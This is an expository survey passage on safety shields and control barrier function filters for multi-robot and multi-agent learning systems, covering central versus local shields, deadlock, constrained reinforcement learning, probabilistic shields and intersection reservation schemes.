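A central shield keeps an advantage when the best joint action depends on something that only one agent knows. Suppose each robot at the doorway has an independent 50% chance at every step of carrying an urgent delivery, which is lost unless the robot goes through at once. The robots cannot see each other's deliveries. A central shield that receives both proposals can let a delivery through whenever at least one robot has one, which happens in 75% of steps. With local lists, only one robot can have permission to go at each step, and it has a delivery 50% of the time. Taking turns would be fairer but would not raise this rate.

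The robots could also reach 75% without a central shield if agent 1 told agent 2 whether it had a delivery and agent 2 went only when agent 1 had none. The central shield's advantage in this case comes from shared information, and any design with the same information could match it.

Sometimes local shields cannot guarantee safety without communication. In Melcer and colleagues' example, the agents must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. If neither agent could tell which state they were in, no local shields could keep them safe unless memory helped them tell the states apart, because no joint action is safe in both. A central shield that observed the state could still choose between two safe joint actions in either state.

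The central computation before deployment is also still necessary, except where the designer can use ordered promises. Tracking possible situations, as Yang and Yoshida's shields do, requires more computation. If the shield for the whole system has 20 states, there are more than a million sets of states that a robot might have to consider possible. Yang and Yoshida tested at most three robots, on grids no larger than five by five.

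## Robots in motion: local filters, computing time and deadlock

Most of the shields described so far rely on a finite list of states, but a robot that can move at any speed in any direction has too many states to list. Control theorists instead use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robots are from breaking the safety rule. A filter evaluates the formula for the robots' current state, so it doesn't need a list of other states.

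### Limiting how fast robots approach each other

The Robotarium is a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where remote users run their own code on small wheeled robots. Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, describe the filter that keeps this code from damaging the robots. For two robots at positions xᵢ and xⱼ that must stay at least D apart, the barrier function is

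h = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − D²

It is positive when the robots are further apart than D, zero when they are exactly D apart and negative when they are too close. The filter lets h fall, but not too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −λh

The designer chooses the positive number λ. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. After t seconds, h is at least e^(−λt) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

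This means that two robots a distance d apart on a straight line may approach each other at a combined speed of at most λ(d² − D²)/2d. With D = 1 metre and λ = 1 per second, the limit is 1.33 m/s at a distance of 3 metres, 0.75 m/s at 2 metres and zero at 1 metre.

This formula assumes that robots can change speed instantly. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use a barrier function that allows for braking distance. If the robots can brake at aᵢ and aⱼ, their approach speed must not exceed √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D)). For example, if D is 1 metre, two robots that are 5 metres apart and can each brake at 1 m/s² may approach at up to 4 m/s, because they need 4 metres to stop. This braking formula replaces the repeated elimination that a shield for discrete moves uses to look ahead, but somebody has to find a suitable formula for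 each kind of robot.

### One program for all robots

In the Robotarium, the user's code proposes a velocity ûᵢ for each robot. The central filter finds the closest safe velocities uᵢ by solving

minimize Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖²

subject to dhᵢⱼ/dt ≥ −λhᵢⱼ for every pair of robots, with further constraints for walls and top speeds.

This is a quadratic program, meaning that the quantity to minimize contains squared terms and the constraints are all linear. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The filter makes the smallest total change in velocity, which may mean adjusting several robots slightly instead of stopping one, whereas ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' central shield changes as few robots' actions as possible.

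With N robots on a flat surface, the program has 2N numbers to choose and N(N − 1)/2 pairwise constraints. For 100 robots, that is 200 numbers and 4,950 constraints. The exponential growth that limited ElSayed-Aly and colleagues to three robots therefore comes from listing joint states and actions, not from central control itself.

### Giving each robot a share

A local filter chooses only one robot's velocity, so the designer has to divide each pairwise constraint between the two robots. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) studies filters that give each robot half of the constraint. On a straight line, each robot may then approach the other at a speed of up to λ(d² − D²)/4d. As with Cartesian lists of moves, any velocity one robot's filter allows is safe with any velocity the other's allows.

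The division makes the robots more cautious. Suppose they are 2 metres apart, which limits their combined approach speed to 0.75 m/s. Orange is parked, and blue's code proposes driving towards it at 1 m/s. The central program slows blue to 0.875 m/s and makes orange back away at 0.125 m/s. With local filters, orange stays where it is and blue slows to 0.375 m/s. If orange were driving away at 1 m/s, the central program would let blue follow at full speed, since the distance between them would not change. Blue's local filter would still limit it to 0.375 m/s.

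In this simple version, a robot only needs to measure where its neighbours are relative to itself. It doesn't need to know their goals or proposed velocities, and it can ignore any robot so far away that even driving straight at it would satisfy the constraint.

Robots with limited acceleration need more information. Wang and colleagues divide each constraint in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits and compare three ways of doing so. All three use the neighbour's relative position and velocity, which sensors can measure. Two also require the neighbour's acceleration limit, so the robot has to recognize the neighbour's type or receive the limit by radio. When it can do neither, Wang and colleagues have it estimate the limit from how the neighbour moves.

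### Computing times in the Robotarium

Pickem and colleagues timed both versions on one computer with a 3.6 GHz processor. The table includes the total time for the local programs, calculated from the time per robot.

| Robots | Pairwise constraints | Central program | All local programs | Local time per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 5.6 ms | 32 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 40 | 780 | 11.6 ms | 140 ms | 3.5 ms |
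| 100 | 4,950 | 78.0 ms | 540 ms | 5.4 ms |

The computing time per robot stays below 10 milliseconds because the number of neighbours is limited. With a safety distance of 8 centimetres, at most 26 other robots fit within 20 centimetres of any one robot.

Pickem and colleagues estimated the 5.4 milliseconds by solving the programs of all 100 robots on a single computer and dividing the total time by 100, as if the robots had worked in parallel. On that computer, the central program was about seven times as fast as the local ones together. The local version is faster only if every robot carries its own processor, and the Robotarium's robots have 160 MHz chips that would probably take much longer than the computer did. Individual robots' times also differ from the average, because a robot in a crowd has more constraints than one at the edge.

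The Robotarium's camera updates the robots' positions 30 times a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each computation. The central program meets that limit with 40 robots but not with 100. When Pickem and colleagues wrote, the laboratory had at most 20 robots and ran the filter on a central server. Computing time is no reason to prefer local filters for a fleet of that size.

### When a robot cannot do its share

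If robots can change velocity instantly, the filter always has a solution, because standing still satisfies every constraint as long as no robots are already too close. Robots with limited acceleration may be unable to stop in time, and some robots, such as car-like ones, cannot move sideways out of another robot's way. A robot's local program may then have no solution, in which case the safety proof no longer applies.

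Equal shares make this more likely in mixed teams. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, therefore base each robot's share on how strongly it can accelerate along the line between the two robots, and reduce any share that still exceeds what the robot can do. They tested the method on five types of robot, ranging from one that can accelerate in any direction to one that can only drive forwards, with up to 30 robots in simulation and five real ones. More robots completed their tasks and fewer violated the safety distance than with the comparison methods. Programs without a solution also became less common, but still occurred. No division of the work can help if two robots together cannot brake or swerve hard enough.

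### Learning the barrier function

For robots with complicated dynamics, finding a barrier function by hand is extremely difficult. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, train two neural networks together, one for the barrier function and one for the robot's policy. Both take only the robot's own state and those of nearby robots as input. Training penalizes the networks whenever they violate one of three conditions:

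- The function must be non-negative in the states where robots start.
- It must be negative in dangerous states.
- While it is non-negative, it must not fall faster than the permitted rate.

Qin and colleagues prove that the whole group is safe if these conditions hold for every robot in every situation. But training can only check the conditions in the situations it samples, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting robots are not completely safe. After training, the robots can also use the learned function to correct actions that would make its value fall too fast, which reduces violations but does not rule them out.

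The networks were trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024. In simulations with 32 ground robots or drones, the method kept a high safety rate, while the comparison methods did much worse. One test run with 32 drones took about 200 seconds, compared with an estimated 70 hours for an earlier method with a hand-designed barrier function.

These results are less impressive than they sound, partly because Qin and colleagues enlarged the space as they added agents, so the 1,024 agents were about as crowded as the original 8. The safety rate is also an average over agents and moments, not the share of runs without a collision. With 1,024 agents, a rate of 99.9% would mean that about one agent was in a dangerous state at any given time.

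Later methods represent the robots as a graph that links any two close enough to affect each other. A neural network passes information along these links, so it can handle any number of neighbours. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how these methods developed. The first, GCBF, learned a barrier function and a policy from the graph. Its successor, GCBF+, also trains on solutions of the quadratic program and accounts for the limits of the robots' motors.

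Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, still solve one central quadratic program for all robots during training, because the safety constraints tie neighbouring robots' actions together. The policy learns to imitate the program's solutions from local information. This resembles how Gadipudi and colleagues taught robots to do without their filter. Bousias and colleagues also build symmetries into the network. For example, if the scene rotates, the robots' actions rotate with it, so the network does not have to learn the same manoeuvre separately for every direction. In their simulations, this improved safety and the share of completed tasks.

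Graph methods usually assume that all robots move alike, or give the network a label for each type, which doesn't help with types absent from training. Kim, Cho and colleagues instead describe each robot by how much it could change its velocity in each direction within a short time. In one of their tests, five robots moved among three obstacles in a space 3.8 metres square, and one robot was of a forward-only type absent from training. The robots avoided each other and the obstacles, whereas robots trained with type labels collided.

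### Proofs and test results

The Robotarium uses both proved and measured safety. By default, the filter protects the robots, and the proof applies to any code a user uploads, provided that positions are accurate, the robots move as instructed and updates are frequent. If the central program took 78 milliseconds, two robots driving towards each other at their top speed of 10 cm/s could come 1.6 centimetres closer before the next correction.

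Users can also have the filter switched off if their code causes little damage in simulation. The Robotarium simulates the code 50 times with random errors in the robots' starting positions, motion and camera readings. The damage, measured by the energy lost in collisions, must stay below set limits for each robot and for the group. Occasional light collisions are acceptable for these robots, which weigh 60 grams and cost about $60 to build, but would not be acceptable for cars.

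The evidence that learned barrier functions keep robots safe comes only from tests. High safety rates in these tests suggest that robots will usually be safe in similar conditions, but a crowd denser than any tested could be much more dangerous.

### How filtered robots get stuck

Grover and colleagues proved that two robots with local filters always deadlock before reaching their goals if both start on the line through those goals and each has to get past the other.

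Suppose blue starts 4 metres to the left of a central point, with its goal 5 metres to the right of it. Orange starts 4 metres to the right, with its goal 5 metres to the left. Each robot's code proposes a speed of 0.1 m/s for every metre remaining to its goal. As before, the safety distance is 1 metre, λ is 1 per second and each filter takes half of the constraint.

| Distance between robots | Proposed speed of each | Highest speed each filter allows |
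|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.90 m/s | 1.97 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.65 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.55 m/s | 0 |

The filters begin to slow the robots when they are just under 3 metres apart. Ten seconds later, the robots are less than a millimetre from the safety distance and have practically stopped, with more than 5 metres left to go.

The robots have plenty of room to drive around each other, but the filter never steers them that way. Blue's code sets a proposed velocity of 0.55 m/s straight ahead, and the constraint only forbids moving closer. Moving sideways would satisfy the constraint, but it would differ more from the proposed velocity than standing still does, so the program returns a velocity of zero.

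Grover and colleagues describe deadlock as a balance of forces. When robot i is stuck, its proposed velocity satisfies

ûᵢ + ½ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ) = 0

The sum covers the robots exactly the safety distance from robot i. Each number μᵢⱼ is zero or positive and acts like the stiffness of a spring that pushes robot i away from robot j. In the example, blue's proposal would move it right at 0.55 m/s, and the constraint cancels this motion with μ = 1.1. Every robot in a deadlock is at the safety distance from at least one other robot, so deadlock occurs at the edge of the safe set. The robots' braking ability doesn't change this pattern. Grover, Liu and Sycara had already found the same balance for robots with limited acceleration in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (2019).

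Exact alignment is rare in practice. When Grover and colleagues tested two real robots, sensor noise made deadlock so hard to produce that they had to start the robots already deadlocked. But three real robots crossing from the corners of a triangle to the opposite side did get stuck, and somebody had to intervene. The number of possible deadlock arrangements also grows quickly with the number of robots. Grover and colleagues counted 4 for three robots and 18 for four, and their lower bound for ten is almost 2 million.

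### Why a central filter can also deadlock

Solving one quadratic program for all robots does not remove this problem. When blue and orange are 1 metre apart, their combined approach speed must be zero, but their proposed speeds add up to 1.1 m/s. The central program finds the smallest total change by taking 0.55 m/s from each, so both stop. It does not send them around each other, because any sideways movement would add to the total change.

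If blue proposed 0.75 m/s and orange 0.35 m/s, the program would still subtract 0.55 m/s from each. Blue would then drive forwards at 0.2 m/s while orange backed away at the same speed. As blue got closer to its goal, its proposed speed would fall and orange's would rise until the two were equal, and the robots would deadlock even with the central filter, just in a different place.

The filter has all the information it needs to resolve the conflict, but it optimizes only the robots' current velocities. Passing another robot requires a detour that looks worse at first but helps later, so preventing deadlock takes planning or a rule for who gives way.

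### Pushing the robots out of deadlock

The simplest remedy is to give stuck robots a small random push. The robots stay safe if the designer adds the push to the proposed velocity before the filter, but a push added after the filter could cause a collision. In the head-on example, a slight sideways movement may be enough for the robots to pass each other, but Grover and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed. The filter that caused the deadlock still applies after the push and may cause another.

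Grover and colleagues replace the random push with a planned manoeuvre. Once two robots have stopped short of their goals, they circle each other at exactly the safety distance until they have swapped places, then drive to their goals. The paper proves that the robots neither collide nor get stuck again. The method also works for three robots that are all at the safety distance from one another. It preserves safety and progress only for these small groups, and only with enough room to turn. The robots must also know each other's goals to decide how far to rotate, which the local filters alone did not require.

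*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts the manoeuvre before the robots stop. Each robot calculates how close it is to violating its distance constraints. As the risk rises, its controller temporarily rotates the direction of its goal, so that the pull towards the goal no longer lines up with the push from the other robot. A robot far from the others keeps its normal course. The method is not limited to three robots, but the risk calculation uses the positions and velocities of all the others, so in a large fleet it needs more than local information.

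### Deciding who goes first

Many deadlocks arise because the robots are in mirror-image situations and respond in the same way. A traffic convention can resolve some of them. If blue and orange both pass on the right, they get around each other without exchanging messages. But Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023) note in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* that many rules of this kind do not extend beyond three robots. Passing on the right also does not help at a doorway wide enough for only one robot.

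Chandra and colleagues therefore make robots change speed instead of direction. Suppose two robots of the same length are heading for the same doorway and each is one robot length away. To clear the doorway before the other arrives, one robot has to travel two lengths while the other travels one, so it must be twice as fast. If they started four lengths away, it would only need to be 25% faster. Each robot detects a likely conflict from the angle between their relative position and relative velocity. The method then finds the smallest change that makes one robot at least twice as fast as the other.

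These speed requirements enter the same optimization as the barrier functions, so the robots do not give up safety for progress. But the proof that suitable speeds exist does not account for limits on the robots' controls. The rule can also make some robots very slow in a crowd. If ten robots approach the same doorway and every pair's speeds must differ by at least a factor of two, the slowest robot moves at most 1/512 as fast as the fastest. Changing speed alone cannot resolve the head-on example, because both robots need to travel along the same line.

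If two robots have exactly the same speed, neither has a reason to go first, so Chandra and colleagues use a central auction to decide. They expect such ties to be rare, but the problem shows that identical robots following identical rules need something to tell them apart, such as a random number, a fixed priority or a central decision.

*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) applies the same idea to robots that work directly from the points measured by their sensors, without exact information about other robots' positions. In simulated doorways and intersections, every robot reached its goal without a collision or deadlock, while the other methods tested failed. This is strong evidence for these situations, but it does not prove that larger groups would always get through.

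### Planning the whole journey

A central planner can search for paths that take every robot to its goal without a collision. In a narrow corridor, for example, it can make blue back up to a wider place and wait while orange passes. A filter that stays as close as possible to blue's proposed velocity would never begin such a detour. If the planner finds a complete set of paths and the robots follow them on schedule, the plan guarantees safety and progress.

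The planner has to consider combinations of whole paths, so the exponential growth that the quadratic program avoided can return. Grover and colleagues describe an earlier compromise in which robots plan their own paths, add waiting times to avoid collisions and look for other paths if they still get stuck. Auctions and reservations for a doorway need even less planning, but the robots have to exchange messages, and serving them in order of arrival can cause long waits when several arrive at once.

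Robots following a plan still need the filter, because a robot that slips or arrives late may be in another robot's way, and the filter can then prevent a collision. But each time the filter slows a robot, it may put that robot further behind schedule and make the original plan unworkable. The planner therefore has to monitor progress and replan before the delays cause a new deadlock.

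## When agents keep learning, or some carry no shield

Agents that keep learning change their behaviour, and each change alters the environment for the others. Suppose blue and orange have met in cells 3 and 4 of the corridor 1,000 times, and orange has never moved left. Blue can estimate from this record that staying put has less than about a 0.3% chance of causing a collision. If orange then learns that moving left earns more reward and does so in half of all meetings, the chance becomes 50%. Blue's estimate was reasonable when it was made, but orange's policy has since changed.

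A shield avoids this problem if its proof covers every action the agents may take, however unlikely. Under the local lists from earlier sections, blue may move left or stay, and orange may stay or move right. All four combinations are safe, so neither robot can cause a collision by changing how often it picks each action. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that a shielded agent is safe under any policy, both while it learns and after deployment. Yang and Yoshida checked their local shields with a program that considers every choice the shields permit, without assuming any probabilities. Learners behind those shields had no collisions during training, while unshielded learners did collide, though less often as training went on.

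This guarantee holds when agents change what they choose, as long as what they can do stays the same. If an upgrade lets orange move two cells per step, the designer has to recompute the lists.

The agents also have to change lists at the same time. Suppose the designer switches to the pair of lists that gives orange the right of way, under which orange may do anything and blue must move left. If orange gets its new list one step before blue does, orange may move left while blue stays, and they can collide even though the old and new pairs of lists are both safe. *VACS* (2026), which builds shields for groups of reasoning agents, assumes that all agents act in synchronized rounds, and its guarantee does not cover asynchronous updates.

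### Limiting the average violation

Constrained learning needs no model of the environment. The agents look for policies that earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations within a limit d:

maximize J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

Here θ stands for the parameters of the agents' policies, J_R is the expected total reward and J_C is the expected total cost, such as the number of collisions per episode. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, describe the standard approach, which combines the two in a single quantity:

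L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d)

The number λ works like a penalty for each collision, but it changes during training. After each round, the algorithm adjusts the policies to raise L and then updates the penalty:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(J_C(θₖ) − d))

For example, suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode, λ is 5 and the step size η is 10. If the agents average 0.5 collisions, λ rises to 5 + 10 × 0.4 = 9. If the average then drops to 0.05, λ falls to 8.5.

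Most such methods use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, a neural network called a critic uses information about all the agents to estimate their future reward and cost. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations, so the agents can act without the critic after training. But nothing then blocks an unsafe action. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning under Constrained Communications* (2026) warns that agents trained this way can be brittle, and can take a lot of resources to retrain, when teammates join or leave or the environment differs from training.

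### Updating one agent at a time

Several agents can each make a safe change to their policies and still be unsafe together, because each assumed that the others would stay the same. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, prove a limit on this effect. After an update, agent i's expected cost is at most

its old cost + the estimated effect of its own change + ν Σₕ Dₕ

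where Dₕ measures how much agent h's policy changes in the state where it changes most. The sum covers all agents, so an agent's cost can rise because of changes it did not make.

The MACPO algorithm updates the agents one after another in random order. Each agent may use only the safety margin that earlier agents have left. In the algorithm's ideal form, the reward never falls and every constraint holds after every update.

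The ideal form permits only tiny updates. The factor ν equals 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest effect of a single action on expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600, so if an agent is 1 unit below its cost limit, all agents' changes together may total only about 0.000025. The practical version replaces the largest change in any state with an average over sampled states, which allows bigger steps but can produce a policy that breaks a constraint. When that happens, the algorithm makes a corrective update that only reduces cost.

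Gu and colleagues also present MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable penalty like λ. It is simpler and faster, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee that agents meet hard safety constraints.

Both algorithms were tested on simulated robots in which each agent controls part of the body. In one task, four agents each move two joints of a four-legged robot that must avoid unsafe areas. Over five random seeds, both methods started with unsafe policies and soon brought unsafe behavior close to zero on average. Three ordinary learning methods kept violating the constraints, although one of them, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the safe methods on every task. The agents controlling a robot always train together and share a goal, so these tests do not show how the methods would cope with unfamiliar agents.

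### Who should pay for a shared violation?

When several agents cause a violation together, penalizing them all equally can teach them the wrong behavior. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots carrying a large load towards an obstacle. One robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the team gets stuck.

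The method calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the safety margin and divides the cost in proportion. If the three robots' shares of the influence are 60%, 20% and 20%, a violation with a cost of 1 assigns them costs of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6 instead of 1 each, which leaves the average unchanged. In the transport task, the method finished safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other constrained methods. In a traffic task, it let 50% to 68% more traffic through. The calculation needs a model of the robots' motion, which the other constrained methods don't need.

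### Training with information from nearby agents

A critic that uses the state of every agent becomes impractical in a large group. In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) train each agent using only information from agents within κ steps of it in a network. They assume that agents influence each other less the further apart they are, which limits how much an agent loses by ignoring distant ones. Their method, Scal-MAPPO-L, updates the agents one after another, as MACPO does.

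Zhang, Li and colleagues found that, with κ of at least 3, the method approached or exceeded the performance of MAPPO-Lagrangian in some environments. One test used the four-legged robot with four agents. If κ counts links between neighbours, a κ of 3 reaches every agent in any connected group of four, so this test gives little evidence of how well agents learn from partial information. The comparison also covers overall performance, not how often the agents violated a constraint.

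### Aiming for no violations at all

Adjustable penalties have a problem when the limit d is zero. Because the cost is never negative, the update can raise λ but never lower it. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues define safety for robots as zero violations and report that existing constrained methods train unstably under this definition.

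*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents DGPPO, in which agents learn a barrier function together with their policies and need no model of the dynamics. This function, V, estimates the worst violation that will occur if the agents keep their current policies, so here a positive value means danger. From a safe state, V may rise at most 30% of the way to zero in one step. Wherever an agent's action would break this condition, training leaves out the task objective and only reduces the violation.

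DGPPO counts satisfied conditions as zero when it averages over an agent's actions, so actions that satisfy the condition can't cancel out those that break it. Suppose half of an agent's actions satisfy the condition by a margin of 1 (counted as −1) and the other half break it by 0.5 (counted as +0.5). The ordinary average is −0.25, which looks safe. With the satisfied conditions counted as zero, the average is 0.25, and the agent has to keep improving.

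The researchers tested DGPPO with three agents in seven environments, and with five and seven agents in one of them. Its safety rate, the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run, was close to 100% in every test. Methods with fixed penalties and versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian tended to be either safe or good at the task, depending on their settings. The official MAPPO-Lagrangian code updates its penalties with a step size of only 10⁻⁷, so they hardly move from their starting values. When the researchers raised the step size to 0.1, safety and performance fluctuated sharply during training.

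Like blue's estimate in the corridor, DGPPO's barrier function predicts what will happen under the current policies, so V may become inaccurate if another agent learns something new after deployment. Zhang, So and colleagues acknowledge that safety is guaranteed only if the condition holds in every state, which is hard to achieve by learning.

### What a low average can hide

A limit of 0.1 collisions per episode allows one collision in every ten episodes, or ten collisions in one episode out of a hundred. Likewise, a large group can fail often even when the safety rate per agent is high, as DGPPO's is.

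Discounting can hide late violations. In Gu and colleagues' constraint, a cost at step t counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start. Zheng and colleagues leave out the discount for this reason and penalize the worst violation in the episode, whenever it happens.

Even an accurate average describes only the conditions under which it was measured. Constrained learning is still useful alongside a shield, because the shield makes fewer corrections when agents rarely propose unsafe actions.

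### Learning the shield itself

The learned shields of Melcer and colleagues also need no model, but they depend less on the agents' current policies. Their networks learn which joint actions cause a violation in each state. If one robot moves left into another that stays put, they collide regardless of what either usually does, so a shield that has learned these joint actions correctly remains safe when policies change.

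Joint actions that nobody has tried are hard to learn about. If orange never moves left during training, the networks have no evidence that it could be dangerous for blue to stay. When orange later moves left, the lists may allow the collision and improve only afterwards. A shield computed from a model would have forbidden that joint action in advance.

A shield that changes during training also makes learning harder. Melcer and colleagues found that an agent's preferred action could become around 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next most likely one. If the shield then blocked the preferred action, the next update could be so large that the calculation failed. They prevent this by stopping training from raising this ratio above about 500 million.

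In one grid task, each step carried a small penalty and a collision ended the episode, so the robots at first learned to collide immediately. The learned shield soon blocked this, which forced them to look for their goals instead. Robots trained with the other methods had to find the goals by chance.

### Shields that only reduce the odds

A probabilistic shield makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a shield that changes its probability of choosing action a in state s from π(a|s) to

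π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) π(a|s) / P(safe|s)

where P(safe|s, a) is the estimated probability that the action is safe, and P(safe|s) is its average over the agent's original policy.

Suppose two robots at a doorway, orange and blue, each enter half the time and collide if both enter. Entering is then safe with probability 0.5 and waiting is always safe, so each robot's average probability of acting safely is 0.75. Each shield lowers the probability of entering to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 1/3, which reduces the chance of a collision from 25% to about 11%. If orange then loses its shield and learns to enter every time, while blue's shield still uses its old estimate, the chance of a collision rises to 33%.

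Chatterji and Acar prove that the shielded policies are at least as safe as the original ones in expectation, but not that they are safe at every step. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) aims for a more informative guarantee for a single agent by putting an upper limit on the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

In Chatterji and Acar's experiments, "safe" often means cooperative. In the game Stag-Hunt, two players earn most by hunting a stag together, but each can earn a smaller, certain reward by hunting a hare. Unshielded agents settled on hunting hares and earned 2 per step, while agents whose shield forbade hares earned 5. That shield left them only one action, which the designer already knew was the right one, so the result doesn't show that the agents learned to cooperate.

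In a grid version that gave the agents more freedom, two agents could harvest plants safely, hunt stags together, or risk a penalty by hunting alone.

| Shield | Stags per episode | Penalties for hunting alone | Reward in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 5.50 | 16 |
| Weak | 12.80 | 14.25 | 80 |
| Strong | 77.32 | 11.07 | 393 |

The shields greatly increased cooperation and reward, but they also at least doubled the number of penalties. Whether the shielded agents were safer depends on whether safety means following the cooperative rule or avoiding failed hunts.

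### When only some agents have shields

Chatterji and Acar also tested groups of five agents in which from zero to all five had shields. In a public goods game, each agent has some money and either keeps it or pays it into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally among all five. The shields made agents always pay.

When f was between 1 and 5, groups with more shielded agents cooperated more and earned more in total. Some of this increase is automatic, because shielded agents must cooperate. But unshielded agents also cooperated more when they shared a neural network with shielded ones, because training the shielded agents changed the shared network. On the stag-hunting grid, shielding two of the five agents was enough to make a large difference in groups that shared a whole network.

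An agent with its own network has no such reason to cooperate. Suppose each agent starts with 1 coin and f is 2.5. An agent that puts its coin in the pot gets only 0.5 back from it, so an unshielded agent that maximizes its own reward keeps its coin.

| Shielded agents | Reward of each shielded agent | Reward of each unshielded agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None in the group | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
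| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | None in the group |

All five agents do better when they all have shields than when none do, but an agent always gains by being the one without a shield. An agent that is the only one with a shield earns half what it would if no agent had one. Chatterji and Acar's encouraging results therefore apply mainly to groups that one developer trains together, not to agents from competing companies.

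### Taking advantage of a cautious agent

The same problem affects collision avoidance. Melcer says local shields aim to keep agents jointly safe "as long as each agent acts according to its own shield". An agent might not do so because its owner never installed a shield, because the shield slows it down, or by mistake, as with a faulty language-model agent.

Suppose blue and orange use the doorway repeatedly, and each passage earns 1. If both have shields and take turns, each averages 0.5 per step. Now suppose orange has no shield, and blue's shield lets blue enter only when orange has stopped too far away to reach the doorway. Orange can learn never to stop, so that it earns 1 per step and blue earns nothing. Blue's shield prevents collisions by keeping blue out of the doorway, and orange's learning algorithm reinforces the behaviour because it earns more reward.

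If blue's shield relied on orange to wait every other step, blue would enter on its turn and the robots would collide. Orange might eventually learn to wait, but only after collisions had caused damage.

In a large fleet, it may be unclear which agent has no shield. If any one of 50 robots might be unshielded, each robot has to treat every neighbour as a possible danger. The whole fleet can then lose the permissiveness it gained from relying on promises.

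A robot that loses its shield can be more dangerous than one that never had one, because agents can come to depend on their shields. In the Snake experiments, this happened even when Könighofer and colleagues penalized the snakes 100 points for every blocked action.

### When a central shield cannot command everyone

A central shield that replaces unsafe actions, like the one from ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, can enforce safety only through agents that accept its replacements. All other agents count as part of the environment in the safety game.

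If the shield controls blue but not orange, and both robots move at the same time, blue's only safe move from cell 3 is left. An independent local check also allows only that move. Central control adds nothing here because the shield controls no other agent that it could coordinate with blue.

A central shield can help when several agents comply. Suppose green is in cell 2 behind blue, and the unshielded orange robot is in cell 4. Blue can retreat only if green moves too. A central shield can send both left in the same step, which is safe whatever orange does. Independent checks would leave blue without a safe move, because green might stay. Local lists designed together could also make both robots retreat, but green would have to know that orange was there.

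After that step, green is in cell 1, blue is in cell 2 and orange may be in cell 3. If there is a wall behind green, orange can cause a collision on the next step whatever the other two do. A shield that commands only blue and green can't guarantee safety from that position, so it would have to keep them from entering that part of the corridor. The alternative is to control orange another way, for example with a gate that admits only robots whose shields are working.

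## Road and air traffic

In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008), a computer called the intersection manager replaces the traffic lights at a road junction. It admits a driverless car only if the car has reserved the space and time it needs to cross.

### Reserving space in a junction

The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and handles requests in the order they arrive:

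1. An approaching car sends the manager its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager simulates the crossing to find out which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
3. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager confirms the reservation. Otherwise it refuses, and the car has to ask for a different time.

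Suppose a northbound car has reserved a tile from second 10.0 to second 10.4. If an eastbound car requests a crossing that would put it on that tile at second 10.2, the manager refuses. Cars can cross together if they never need the same tile at the same moment.

Each manager centrally controls its own junction, but no computer controls the whole city, so the system resembles the factored shields described earlier. Dresner and Stone reject a single controller for all traffic because it would need enormous computing power, could fail everywhere at once, and would control cars on open roads, where they don't need central control.

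Lost messages cause delays but not collisions. A car that receives no reply has no reservation and must stay out, while the manager treats every confirmation as received and keeps the space free.

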